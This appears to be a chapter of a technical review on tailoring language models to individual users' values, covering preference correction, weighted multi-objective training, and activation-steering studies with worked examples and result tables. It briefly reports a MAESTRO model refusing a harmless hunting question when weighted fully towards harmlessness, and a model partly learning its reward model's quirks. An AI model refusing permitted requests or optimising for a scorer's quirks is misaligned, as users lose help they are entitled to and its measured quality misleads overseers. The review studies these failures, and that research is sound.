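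Some evidence suggests that user corrections help. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), 450 people each judged 20 pairs of actions in moral dilemmas, and 449 others each chose between films in 20 pairs. After each choice, some participants saw three preferences the system had inferred, such as a liking for privacy or for emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. The researchers compared predictions that used these corrections with predictions based on the choices alone. Participants also compared summaries of their preferences produced with and without the corrections. Positive scores in the last column mean that participants preferred the corrected summary.

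| Choices | Type of correction | Change in accuracy on held-out choices | Preference for the corrected summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Change the strength | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the strength | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Corrections improved accuracy in three of the four groups, and they helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. But people preferred the corrected summary even in the group where corrections didn't improve accuracy. A user's approval therefore doesn't prove that a constitution is accurate, and a service should set aside some of the user's choices to test the constitution.

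As with a text profile, users should be able to delete a rule they don't endorse, even if it accurately predicts their choices.

The user also needs to see how the constitution works with the model that will apply it. Clifford and colleagues gave different models the same principles and pairs of answers. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when one model repeated the task. Replacing the model can therefore change what a constitution does even if its text stays the same. A practical safeguard would be to save a few questions that matter to the user and show them the model's new answers after every edit or change of model.

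## How can a model be trained to follow adjustable value weights?

A profile or constitution in the prompt works only as well as the model interprets it. Developers can instead train a model to follow a user's priorities, so that a service only has to change a setting for each person.

This training needs a numerical target. Suppose one reward model scores how well an answer y serves family, and another scores how well it serves success. Call the scores r_i(y). A user's value weights, w_i, state how much each score should count, and they add up to 1. The total reward is

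R(y) = Σ w_i r_i(y)

On the question about the ailing parent, suppose advice to go home scores 0.9 for family and 0.2 for success, while advice to stay scores 0.3 and 0.8. If Marta's weights are 0.8 for family and 0.2 for success, going home gets a weighted total of 0.76 and staying gets 0.40. If Joel's weights are the reverse, the totals are 0.34 and 0.70. The scores must use comparable scales, because if family ran from 0 to 10 and success from 0 to 1, family would dominate the total even at equal weights.

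Researchers put the weights in the input of a single model, combine one model per objective, or train a model on many written descriptions of values. These methods avoid training a separate model for every setting of the weights. If the weights sum to 1 and change in steps of 0.1, two objectives have 11 possible settings, and the 19 Schwartz values have more than 13 million. Most of the experiments use objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so they provide less evidence about personal values than about the methods.

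### Putting the setting in the input

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained models at the chipmaker NVIDIA to take scores as part of the prompt. The scores run from 0 to 9 and cover seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity. The training has four steps:

1. A model learns from human ratings to predict an answer's scores.
2. This predictor labels the answers in other collections of conversations.
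3. A second model learns to write each answer from the question and the answer's scores. It can learn from bad answers too, because their scores mark them as bad.
4. The second model writes new answers with quality set to 9. The predictor scores them, and the model trains on the results.

GPT-4 graded the larger model's answers to 80 questions, and their total score was 104% of ChatGPT 3.5's. But every answer used the same setting, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0, so this result doesn't measure how well the controls work.

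Some combinations of requested scores are impossible to achieve. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with maximum helpfulness and almost no length, and warn that SteerLM may respond unpredictably. SteerLM's original training also doesn't explicitly enforce the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a second version with extra training to bring answers closer to those scores.

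*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) kept the targets but calculated them from the user's weights. With n objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 1/n gets the highest score seen in training as its target. For a smaller weight w, the target is a fraction n × w of the way from the lowest score to the highest. If a user sets harmlessness to 0.8 and helpfulness to 0.2, the system requests maximum harmlessness and a helpfulness score 40% of the way up its range. At equal weights it requests the maximum for both, which may well be unreachable. Training takes little compute because the model learns by imitating scored answers. Yang and colleagues report that it takes about 10% of the GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) needed to train a model for each setting by reinforcement learning.

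Wang and colleagues let users specify a direction instead of targets. The direction is (v₁, v₂), where v₁² + v₂² = 1, and the total reward is v₁r₁ + v₂r₂, where r₁ scores helpfulness and r₂ scores length. The direction (0.8, −0.6) therefore rewards helpfulness and penalises length. Every question has an answer that maximises this total, even if it is neither very helpful nor very short. In each round of training, the model wrote 16 answers for each of five directions, and the researchers trained it on the best answer for each direction.

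When Wang and colleagues scored the responses with their own reward model, this method produced better trade-offs than SteerLM or standard preference training. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with standard training. They suggest that the two judges favor different qualities. If so, the model had partly learned criteria specific to its reward model.

Others have varied the idea. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) uses requested scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In *Steerable Alignment with Conditional Multiobjective Preference Optimization*, Manyika (2024) trained one model to imitate the trade-offs available from several single-attribute models. The model's answers beat those of SteerLM and the single-attribute models in comparisons.

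In MAESTRO, a method from October 2026, the value weights are written as ordinary text. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) start each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and add a short definition of each objective. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model according to those weights.

The best value weights to train on depended on which values were being combined. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but humour and helpfulness required more training at the extremes. MAESTRO therefore shifts training, as it proceeds, towards the weights that currently earn the lowest total reward.

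In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With 100% of the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, elk and others. With equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, it also advises checking local laws and getting a licence. With 100% on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. Someone who cares a lot about avoiding harm could still want an answer, so the refusal probably reflects how the reward model scores harmlessness more than what people mean by it.

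Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with four other methods on harmlessness and helpfulness, using Llama 2 7B, an old model. Averaged over 11 settings, MAESTRO's total reward was 1.32, against 1.12 for the best alternative. In each method's worst setting, the gap was larger (0.76 against 0.41). MAESTRO also stayed ahead when the researchers scored the same answers with reward models not used in training, whereas Rewards-in-Context's results fell sharply. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, MAESTRO had little or no advantage, apparently because the two objectives hardly conflicted.

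Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, move the control into pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their model has a separate input for 844 features with readable descriptions, and an operator can request more or less of each feature or leave it unspecified. Nothing in the conversation can change this input, which helps the operator's settings withstand prompts designed to override them. But the features describe text in general, so someone would have to translate a value profile into them.

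### Combining one model per objective

A developer can also train one model for each objective and combine them once a user has set the weights. *Rewarded soups* (2023) does this by averaging the numbers inside the networks. If θ_i stands for all the numbers in the model for objective i, the combined model is

θ(w) = Σ w_i θ_i

If one of these numbers is 0.50 in the family model and 0.30 in the success model, it becomes 0.46 at Marta's weights. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any other. But the models need the same architecture and starting point, and the average of two networks may not behave like a network trained on the average of their goals. Shi, Chen and colleagues prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) that the best model for a weighted reward is not always an average of the separate models.

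Shi and colleagues combine the models' output probabilities instead. Their rule follows from a standard feature of reinforcement learning for language models, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without it, a model can chase high scores until its answers get worse. For a given question, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y. Training for objective i looks for the probabilities p that maximise

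Σ p(y) r_i(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative for each p(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities' total at 1, gives

p_i(y) = p₀(y) e^(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i

Z_i is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Rearranging the equation recovers the reward from the probabilities:

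r_i(y) = β ln(p_i(y) / p₀(y)) + β ln Z_i

A model trained directly on the total reward would have the same form, with Σ w_i r_i(y) in place of r_i(y). Substituting the recovered rewards and dropping the constants gives

p_w(y) ∝ p₀(y) Π (p_i(y) / p₀(y))^(w_i)

Since the weights add up to 1, the starting model cancels out:

p_w(y) ∝ Π p_i(y)^(w_i)

A service can thus calculate the probabilities for a new user's weights without training a model for that user.

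Suppose the only possible answers are "go home" and "stay". The family model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the success model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. At equal weights, the products are √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.49 and √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.37. Dividing each by their total gives about 0.57 for "go home" and 0.43 for "stay". At Marta's weights, the products are 0.8^0.8 × 0.3^0.2 ≈ 0.66 and 0.2^0.8 × 0.7^0.2 ≈ 0.26, and the same division gives about 0.72 and 0.28.

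The result is exact only if all the models started from the same p₀, were trained with the same β and reached the best solution for their objective. It also applies to whole answers, but a model writes one token at a time and no system could check every possible answer. Shi and colleagues therefore apply the rule to each next token as an approximation, which requires the models to divide text into the same tokens.

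The rule seems to work despite some departures from these assumptions, since the researchers also used it successfully on models of different sizes. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it produced 12.8% more reward than averaging the networks. When balancing harmlessness against humour, it did worse than models trained separately for each setting. Its main drawback is that every model has to process every token at run time. Storing each model as a small add-on, like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's per-value adapters, reduces the memory needed.

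### Training on many written descriptions

Weights only cover objectives that somebody has already defined and scored. A model trained on enough written descriptions of what people want may also learn to follow new descriptions. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) describes an early attempt, a seven-billion-parameter model called Janus. The researchers collected 65,653 instructions, removed some of the preferences already written into them and added more detailed ones as system messages.

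In one example chosen by its developers, Janus follows a system message asking for a straightforward, logic-based approach more closely than GPT-4 does. This is only one example, and the message is about how to reason, not what to value. The trained version of Reflect is better evidence that the idea works, because it learned to follow principles it had never seen.

### Rewarding the right answer for a stated perspective

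Imitating good answers doesn't necessarily teach a model to reason from a value to a conclusion. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches this better. Their models received a question and a perspective, reasoned in writing and then picked an answer. The reward was 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other, whatever the reasoning.

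The experiments used two datasets. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model is given an action, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and decides whether a value, such as "the right to life and wellbeing", supports it, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, the model predicts the most common survey answer in a demographic group, such as liberals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

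| Training | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen | OpinionQA, Llama | OpinionQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to reason | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Correct answers only | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Human-written reasoning | 78.7 | 79.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reasoning written by GPT-4.1 Mini | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

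Reinforcement learning scored highest in every column, although its lead over training on correct answers was under one point for Qwen on OpinionQA. Both small models trained this way also outscored GPT-4.1, which scored 76.5% and 66.3% without extra training. On Llama, reinforcement learning needed 10% to 20% of the examples to match the other training methods on Value Kaleidoscope, and 25% to 30% on OpinionQA.

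Llama's answers became harder to infer from its written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave another model the question and the reasoning, but not the perspective, and asked it which answer Llama had picked. It was right 77% of the time on Value Kaleidoscope and 70% on OpinionQA, compared with 90% and 95% after training on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning. The researchers read 20 of the failures, and in all of them the reasoning considered more than one viewpoint, with phrases such as "on the other hand". Considering several viewpoints may be good practice for an adviser, but it makes the reasoning harder for a user to check.

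This method needs questions with known correct answers, and Marta's question doesn't have one. The experiments also used one perspective at a time, so the models never had to weigh one value against another. Zhang and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take 1,500 to 2,000 GPU hours.

### Changing values without losing knowledge

Training can also change values by accident. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, trained three models on mathematics, medicine and law, and found that this shifted the values the models expressed. Conversely, changing a model's values on purpose can lead it to drop or invent facts to fit the requested values.

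Their system separates the two jobs. A base model, which the researchers leave unchanged, writes an answer, and a smaller model rewrites it. A detector first estimates how strongly the original answer promotes or opposes each of ten Schwartz values, from −1 to 1. If the user asks for something more "conservation-oriented", a translator turns the request into a change in those numbers. The rewriter then receives the original answer and the new target. It trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

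R = (cosine similarity to the target values + 1) + consistency with the original answer

Cosine similarity measures how closely the patterns of two lists of numbers match, regardless of their overall strength. A perfect match scores 1. A rewrite therefore gets the same reward whether the target is 0.5 for tradition and −0.5 for stimulation or 1 and −1, so this part of the reward doesn't teach the rewriter to distinguish a mild request from a strong one. For consistency, another model checks whether the original and the rewrite each follow from the other.

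| Rewriter | Consistency with the original | Similarity to target values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| VISA (Qwen3-4B after training) | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, simple prompt | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, simple prompt | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The training greatly improved consistency but barely changed the match with the target values. Gemini 3 Pro matched them better without any special training. VISA's lead over GPT-4o mini is small on both measures, and only VISA had trained on rewards of this kind. Human judges preferred VISA in 57% of 668 comparisons, which gives it some independent support.

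The consistency score also limits what VISA can do. In the researchers' example, VISA rewrote advice on prioritising tasks and kept all the important recommendations, while GPT-4o added unrelated ideas about sustainability. But if the base model tells Joel to move home, a rewrite that tells him to stay would contradict the original and lose reward, so VISA is better suited to changing how an answer presents its advice than to changing the advice itself. VISA would also preserve any factual errors in the original.

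In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used the rewriter to prepare data for training Qwen3-8B in mathematics. Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 52.2% to 57.7%. Training on the rewritten data raised it to 57.6%, with a 43% smaller unintended shift in values. The method is useful for protecting a model's default values during training, but this is a different goal from following each user's values.

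### Cost, new values and readable controls

Lee and colleagues measured how much compute several methods needed for two objectives. Training a model for each of 11 settings took 102 GPU hours. The table includes their figures for the methods that needed less compute.

| Approach | Training | Running | Adding a value | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting in the input | One model (9 GPU hours for MAESTRO, 20 for Rewards-in-Context) | One model | Usually more training, with a reward for the new value | Numbers |
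| One model per objective | One model per value (19 GPU hours for Rewarded soups) | One averaged model, or all the models at once | Train one more model | Numbers |
| Written descriptions | One model, on a large and varied collection | One model with a longer prompt | Write a description | Sentences |

Training a separate model for each of the 19 Schwartz values would take about 175 GPU hours, at roughly 9 hours per model. A company could easily afford that, but running 19 models for every token would be much harder to justify. MAESTRO avoids this problem, although Lee and colleagues tested it with no more than three objectives.

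Adding a value is easy with separate models, because the existing models don't change. A model that reads its weights as text may not always need retraining for a new value. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of objectives, then changed the prompt to name another pair. The model's answers covered four to five times the range of the untrained model's answers to the same prompts. Both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new.

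A numerical weight can mislead users, even if it looks easy to read, because its meaning depends on the reward model. The humour score in MAESTRO comes from a classifier that favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, so someone who sets humour to 80% might mostly get shorter answers. A weight for tradition or caring could be just as misleading, and the mismatch would be harder to notice. A written description is clearer about what the user wants but, like a text profile, doesn't rank the values. A service could show each weight next to its definition, with sample answers at several settings, so that users can see what the control does before they rely on it.

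## Can values be adjusted inside the network while it writes?

Activation steering acts only while a model is writing, so an operator can strengthen it, weaken it or turn it off between answers.

### From contrasting texts to a steering vector

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents the current token as a list of numbers, h, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. To find a direction for a value, researchers run the model on two sets of texts that differ mainly in that value, average the lists for each set at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other.

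Suppose the lists had only two entries. If the average is (3, 1) for advice that puts family first and (1, 1) for advice that doesn't, the difference is (2, 0). Scaling this to a length of 1 gives the direction d = (1, 0). As the model writes, the system replaces h with

h' = h + αd

where α sets the strength. If h is (0.4, 2) at some token and α is 0.5, then h' is (0.9, 2). Later layers work from the changed list, so the probabilities of the next token change too. A negative α pushes the text away from the value.

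The contrasting texts can be pairs of answers, as in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, or they can differ only in their prompts. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) ran a model on 1,255 questions about climate change, once with a neutral prompt and once with a persona who cares about a particular value, such as an advocate for environmental justice. They then chose α so that the added numbers were about 15% of the size of h.

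### Why several values interfere

Directions for different values often point partly the same way. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. In the smaller of two Llama models Pan and colleagues studied, the overlaps between the directions for four values ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. The researchers interpret the shared part as a general push to be opinionated, which any of the personas would produce.

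Suppose the directions for caring and tradition overlap by 0.7, and Marta wants more caring but no change in tradition, so her request is w = (1, 0). Adding the caring direction moves the model's activity by 1 along caring and by 0.7 along tradition. A higher α doesn't help, because it increases both movements by the same factor.

The Gram matrix, G, collects all the overlaps. Its entry for values i and j is

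G_ij = d_i · d_j

In Marta's case, its rows are (1, 0.7) and (0.7, 1). If the system uses the request itself as the coefficients, the movement along each direction is Gw = (1, 0.7). To get a movement of exactly w, it needs coefficients that give w when multiplied by G, which are

G⁻¹w = (1/0.51, −0.7/0.51) ≈ (1.96, −1.37)

where 0.51 is 1 − 0.7². The system therefore adds nearly twice as much of the caring direction and subtracts some of the tradition direction. The movement along caring is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 ≈ 1, and the movement along tradition is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 ≈ 0. The correction takes no training, but its coefficients grow quickly with the overlap. At 0.9 they would be about 5.3 and −4.7.

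### What the correction did to the text

Pan and colleagues tested this on 200 climate questions with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. They steered it towards one of four values at a time: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or obligations to future generations. A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the answer that put more emphasis on a given value. The target effect is how often the judge picked the steered answer when comparing emphasis on the requested value, and spillover is the average of that rate over the other three values. Ties count as half, so 50% means no change.

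| Steering | Target effect | Spillover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected with G⁻¹ | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The gap more than doubled, but the target effect rose by only 1.6 points and stayed close to 50%. Most of the increase in the gap came from the other values receiving less emphasis than in the unsteered answers. This doesn't quite match the request, since w = (1, 0) means leaving the second value alone. Exact separation in the geometry gave only weak control of the text, because many further layers of computation lie between a change in h and a finished answer.

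Results also varied by value. The target effect was 60.5% for social justice but 48.8% for future generations, so steering towards future generations did not increase the emphasis on that value. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of direction produced a gap of 1.0 points without the correction and 3.4 points with it.

Some individual answers did improve noticeably. When someone asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation, the researchers steered the model towards factual accuracy. The unsteered answer contained arguments about cost savings and property value, while the steered one contained advice to inspect the attic, take photographs as evidence and measure the insulation's thermal resistance.

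Human annotators partly confirmed the benefit. They judged 240 comparisons and said the steered answer emphasised the target value more in 33% of cases with the correction and 15% without it. Ties counted against the steered answer. For the other values, the figures were 14% and 12%. The annotators thus saw more of the requested value but no reduction in spillover to other values, the reverse of the judge model's results. The sample is too small to show which is right.

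The correction matters more as the number of values grows. With eight values, uncorrected steering raised the other values 3.5 points more than the requested one, while corrected steering raised the requested value 9.0 points more than the others. A system for all 19 Schwartz values would probably need a similar correction.

### When spillover reflects how values are related

Some overlap may come from how values relate to each other rather than from a flaw in the method. *Steering Geometry*, a 2026 study of steering vectors for Schwartz values, found that compatible values have similar directions and conflicting values have low or negative overlaps, which roughly matches their arrangement on the Schwartz circle. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model along one of two cultural axes also moved it along the other.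 Countries' average positions on the two axes correlate at 0.474 in the World Values Survey, so a model that has learned about real societies might well link them.

The correction lets Marta ask for one value without its neighbour. If she wants both, she can give both a positive weight. But the correction can backfire when the requested values are very similar. When Pan and colleagues asked for equal emphasis on two values that overlapped by 0.62, the correction changed the gap between them from −0.5 to 5.5 points, but for two values that overlapped by 0.87, it reduced the gap from 15.5 to 3.5 points. A system could check the overlap first and weaken the correction for close neighbours. The researchers derived a formula for this but left testing it in generated text to future work.

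### A steering vector made from survey answers

All of these vectors start from values that a researcher has named. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a user's survey answers and learns the directions during training.

An encoder first turns the answers into a hidden profile of 32 unlabeled numbers. It learned this by predicting how thousands of respondents had answered other questions. Each number comes with an estimate of its uncertainty, so the system can detect when it has little information about a user.

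A second network, called a hypernetwork because its output controls another network, then converts the profile into a steering vector for Llama 3 8B. The system adds the vector at layer 10 for every token. All users' vectors have the same length and differ only in direction. During training, the researchers left Llama unchanged and adjusted the hypernetwork until the steered model became more likely to pick each user's own answers.

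The encoder's uncertainty also helps the system choose questions. The system draws 64 possible profiles that fit the user's answers so far and estimates how a user with each profile would answer every remaining question. It looks for a question whose answer would separate the profiles in a way that helps predict the target answers, so a question that all 64 would answer the same way is useless. The system updates the profile after each reply and stops once the expected benefit of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first question's expected benefit.

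For 848 people in the United States and Britain who took the World Values Survey, the system asked an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions, or 6%. It kept 94% of the improvement in accuracy that a complete set of answers would have brought. One question was enough for 44% of the improvement, and two were enough for 70%. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, kept 42% with its best stopping rule.

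The saving was smaller on the other two datasets. On PrimeX, which contains Americans' general beliefs about the world and their opinions on subjects such as medicine, the system asked 25% of the questions and kept 63% of the improvement. On Food2D, which contains simulated people who like or dislike spicy and vegetarian food, it asked for about 15 of 20 possible comparisons and kept 96% of the improvement.

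### How VISTA compares with a prompt

Keeping 94% of the improvement matters more if the improvement is large. Xu and colleagues measured its size by giving the system all of a person's available answers and having Llama predict that person's answers to other questions. For comparison, they put the same answers in the prompt of an unsteered Llama. The last two columns show how much more accurate each method was with the person's own profile than with someone else's.

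| Dataset | VISTA | Answers in the prompt | VISTA's gain from the right profile | Prompt's gain from the right profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 64.9% | 62.3% | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |
| PrimeX | 63.3% | 62.9% | 5.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Food2D | 61.4% | 51.9% | 12.1 points | 2.5 points |

VISTA had the higher accuracy on all three datasets, but the results on PrimeX and on the World Values Survey questions where people disagreed most (55.5% against 55.2%) are statistical ties. Its large lead on Food2D came from a soft prefix rather than activation steering. The hypernetwork produced this prefix, a set of 16 learned entries that the model reads as if they were tokens, although they don't correspond to words. The 61.4% accuracy on Food2D is impressive because the simulated people choose with some randomness, so even perfect knowledge of their tastes would give only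 66%.

Training also gave VISTA an advantage. The hypernetwork learned from other people's answers to the same kinds of question, whereas the researchers only recalibrated the prompted model's probabilities. The prompt for the World Values Survey contained about 130 separate answers, and long, unselected profiles like this are known to work poorly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how VISTA would do against a short prompt with only the relevant values.

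Much of the information seems not to reach the language model. A small predictor that used the 32-number profile without Llama got 78.9% of the same World Values Survey answers right. Even with no information about the individual, the predictor scored 72.7%, well above the steered Llama. Improving how the profiles steer Llama would therefore help more than improving the profiles themselves.

Steering can also make answers worse for people with common opinions. On PrimeX, it raised accuracy by 11.2 points when a person disagreed with the majority and lowered it by 3.7 points when they agreed. Overall, accuracy rose by 2.0 points.

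### VISTA's free-text results

Writing free text is much harder than choosing between survey options. For this task, Xu and colleagues again used a soft prefix instead of a steering vector. Llama wrote short opinions on behalf of 686 PrimeX respondents, and a judge model identified which side each text took. Texts based on a respondent's own profile matched that person's survey answer 1.2 points more often than texts based on an average profile. The gain is small, but no prompting method produced a statistically significant one.

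Overall, VISTA's texts matched users' answers 2.7 to 4.3 points more often than texts from the prompting methods or from Llama without a profile. Since knowing the individual user accounts for only 1.2 points of this lead, most of it probably comes from training the model to write like a survey respondent and take a side.

One respondent thought that providing retirement income was not the federal government's job. Without a profile, Llama gave a neutral list of pros and cons. With the respondent's beliefs in the prompt, it argued for a more active government and recited the belief that what happens in life is not always meant to happen. VISTA wrote, "They have no business being involved in retirement income." Prompted texts contained such recitations 78% of the time, compared with less than 1% for VISTA.

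In another test, on Food2D, VISTA's texts suited 23 simulated people 4.4 points better than texts written from a verbal description of their true tastes. VISTA only tied with texts written from a description that also gave the tastes as numbers, which suggests that the verbal description had lost some of the detail.

In these experiments, the model spoke as the user, which is a different task from advising the user. A model that can reproduce Joel's views on pensions may fail to identify how his values bear on his parent's care. Xu and colleagues accept that general values often predict behaviour poorly and leave concrete dilemmas as an open question. Their method for choosing questions has also been tried only with multiple-choice answers.

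### Steering one draft per value

Another way to prevent interference is to never add two directions together. In *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a separate steered draft for each relevant value. A second model then combines the drafts or picks one to work from.

The system selects values automatically from a pool of 31, which includes the ten original Schwartz values, moral theories such as utilitarianism and Ubuntu, and concepts such as honour and karma. A classifier scores how strongly the user's question relates to each value, and the system keeps the top six. When asked about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, it selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. None of these directly covers environmental protection or property rights, which are both on the benchmark's list for this case.

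Unlike Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule, this selection ignores the user's own priorities, so it is less suited to a personal adviser.

VISPA does best at presenting a range of views. On a set of health questions, with Llama 2 7B writing the final answer, it covered 35.9% of the relevant values, compared with 23.1% for a method that prompts the model to adopt several personas. With Qwen2.5 7B, the persona method covered more, 44.3% to VISPA's 36.5%. On a general benchmark, VISPA came closer to the real distribution of people's opinions. For steerable pluralism on the same benchmark, VISPA scored 37.3%, compared with 37.7% for the persona method.

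Automatic selection had a limited benefit. In the steerable tests on health questions, it beat a random choice of six values on five of six models, but a fixed set of the ten Schwartz values beat it on three of the six.

### Stronger steering and less fluent text

If a small α barely changes the text, the obvious response is to raise it. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis (Diaconescu, 2026), measures the effect. It uses PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers from people who often disagree about which answer is better. The study covers only how much toxic language a user tolerates, so it is a narrow test of personal values.

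Diaconescu made one steering vector from all users' preferences, then built separate vectors for individual users by combining directions for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats. Preference accuracy was the share of cases in which steering raised the probability of the user's preferred answer more than that of the rejected answer. The shared vector scored 54.3% and the better kind of personal vector scored 59.9%, compared with 50% for chance. With 197 cases, each score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the personal vectors may not be better.

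Fluency collapsed suddenly as steering strength increased. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and nonsense usually scores high. For the shared vector, perplexity rose from 7.7 without steering to 41 at a strength of 1.5 and more than 48,000 at a strength of 2. The model fell into repetitive loops. Each new token depends on earlier tokens that the system has already steered, so the disturbance builds up over a long answer.

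The personal vectors kept the text fluent at moderate settings, with a perplexity of 6.7 at a strength of 1.75. They differ in length from the shared vector, so the same strength changes the network's activations by a different amount. The accuracy of 59.9% came from a higher strength, 2.5, for which the thesis's summary of results gives no fluency score, so an operator can't assume that the setting with the best preference accuracy also produces readable text.

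A shared vector can also be wrong for a particular person even when the text is fluent. One user had written that assisted suicide should be illegal and preferred an answer that engaged with the argument. Steering made the model less toxic but also made it hedge, which moved it further from what this user wanted.

### Does internal steering beat a good prompt?

The answer depends heavily on the prompt. When Pan and colleagues simply asked the model to emphasise a value, the gap between target effect and spillover was 16.9 points, compared with 14.0 for corrected steering. The difference was not statistically significant. But on a subset of 50 questions, this request was the weakest of three wordings:

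| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Plain request to emphasise the value | 12.6 points |
| Request with a description of the value | 21.5 points |
| Persona who holds the value | 29.2 points |
| Corrected steering | 15.3 points |

A well-worded prompt therefore did nearly twice as well as steering. The researchers instead emphasize that prompts are unpredictable, since rewording one can double its effect, and that a prompt doesn't specify exact weights such as 0.7 and 0.3. Setting exact weights is a real advantage of steering, but the researchers don't claim that nearby weights produce reliably different answers.

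Combining prompting with steering can help, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh also found on Llama. On 100 questions, the plain request combined with steering at half strength produced a gap of 27.7 points, and the text was about as fluent as with steering alone. Pan and colleagues did not combine steering with the persona, so it is unknown whether steering adds anything to the best prompt.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) starts from the premise that activation steering methods "still struggle to outperform prompting". It proposes training them to reproduce the changes that a prompt causes inside the network. VISTA is the main evidence that steering can beat prompting. In its clearest win, a steering vector scored 2.6 points higher than a prompt full of unselected answers.

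The case for steering is stronger in long conversations. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between a steered assistant and a simulated user on three models. They set self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for all people and nature) against power. Without steering, the models favoured self-direction and universalism.

System prompts kept the text fluent, but their effect often faded. In one set of conversations, the system prompt instructed Llama 3.1 8B to favour power and the user pushed the same way, but by the seventh turn the model's answers were shifting back towards universalism. The effect of steering vectors lasted better, but they sometimes made the text incoherent. Steering Qwen3 14B towards security, as Joel would want because he cares about financial safety, gave a coherence score of 25 out of 100 when the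 user also favoured security. A system prompt gave 79. Steering the same model towards self-direction gave 88.

The model's defaults often mattered more than the method. When the assistant's instructions and the user conflicted, the side that matched the default prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. Liscio and colleagues measured values with a detector that reads the model's internal activity, but did not check it against human readers. The finding that coherence declined is easier to trust because the decline is obvious in the text.

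Gentler forms of steering may reduce the damage. Liscio and colleagues tried a version that steers less when the model's activity already points in the intended direction, and Qwen's coherence in the failing case rose from 25 to 46. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes methods that steer only the tokens that need it. On two larger models, these preserved general abilities better than steering every token. The aim was to correct misbehaviour such as dishonesty, so the result may not apply to steering by a user's values.

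On this evidence, internal steering is worth adding to a targeted prompt only if it does better than the prompt alone in tests on the same model. Those tests need to run over whole conversations and include steering toward each side of every value conflict.

### Who can use it

Steering requires access to the model's internals, which is available to the developer of a closed model and to anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. People using an ordinary chat service lack this access, as do companies that pay to send prompts to someone else's model. VISPA partly avoids this limit because only the model that writes the drafts has to be open. A closed model such as ChatGPT can combine the drafts, but it may not preserve the values expressed in them.

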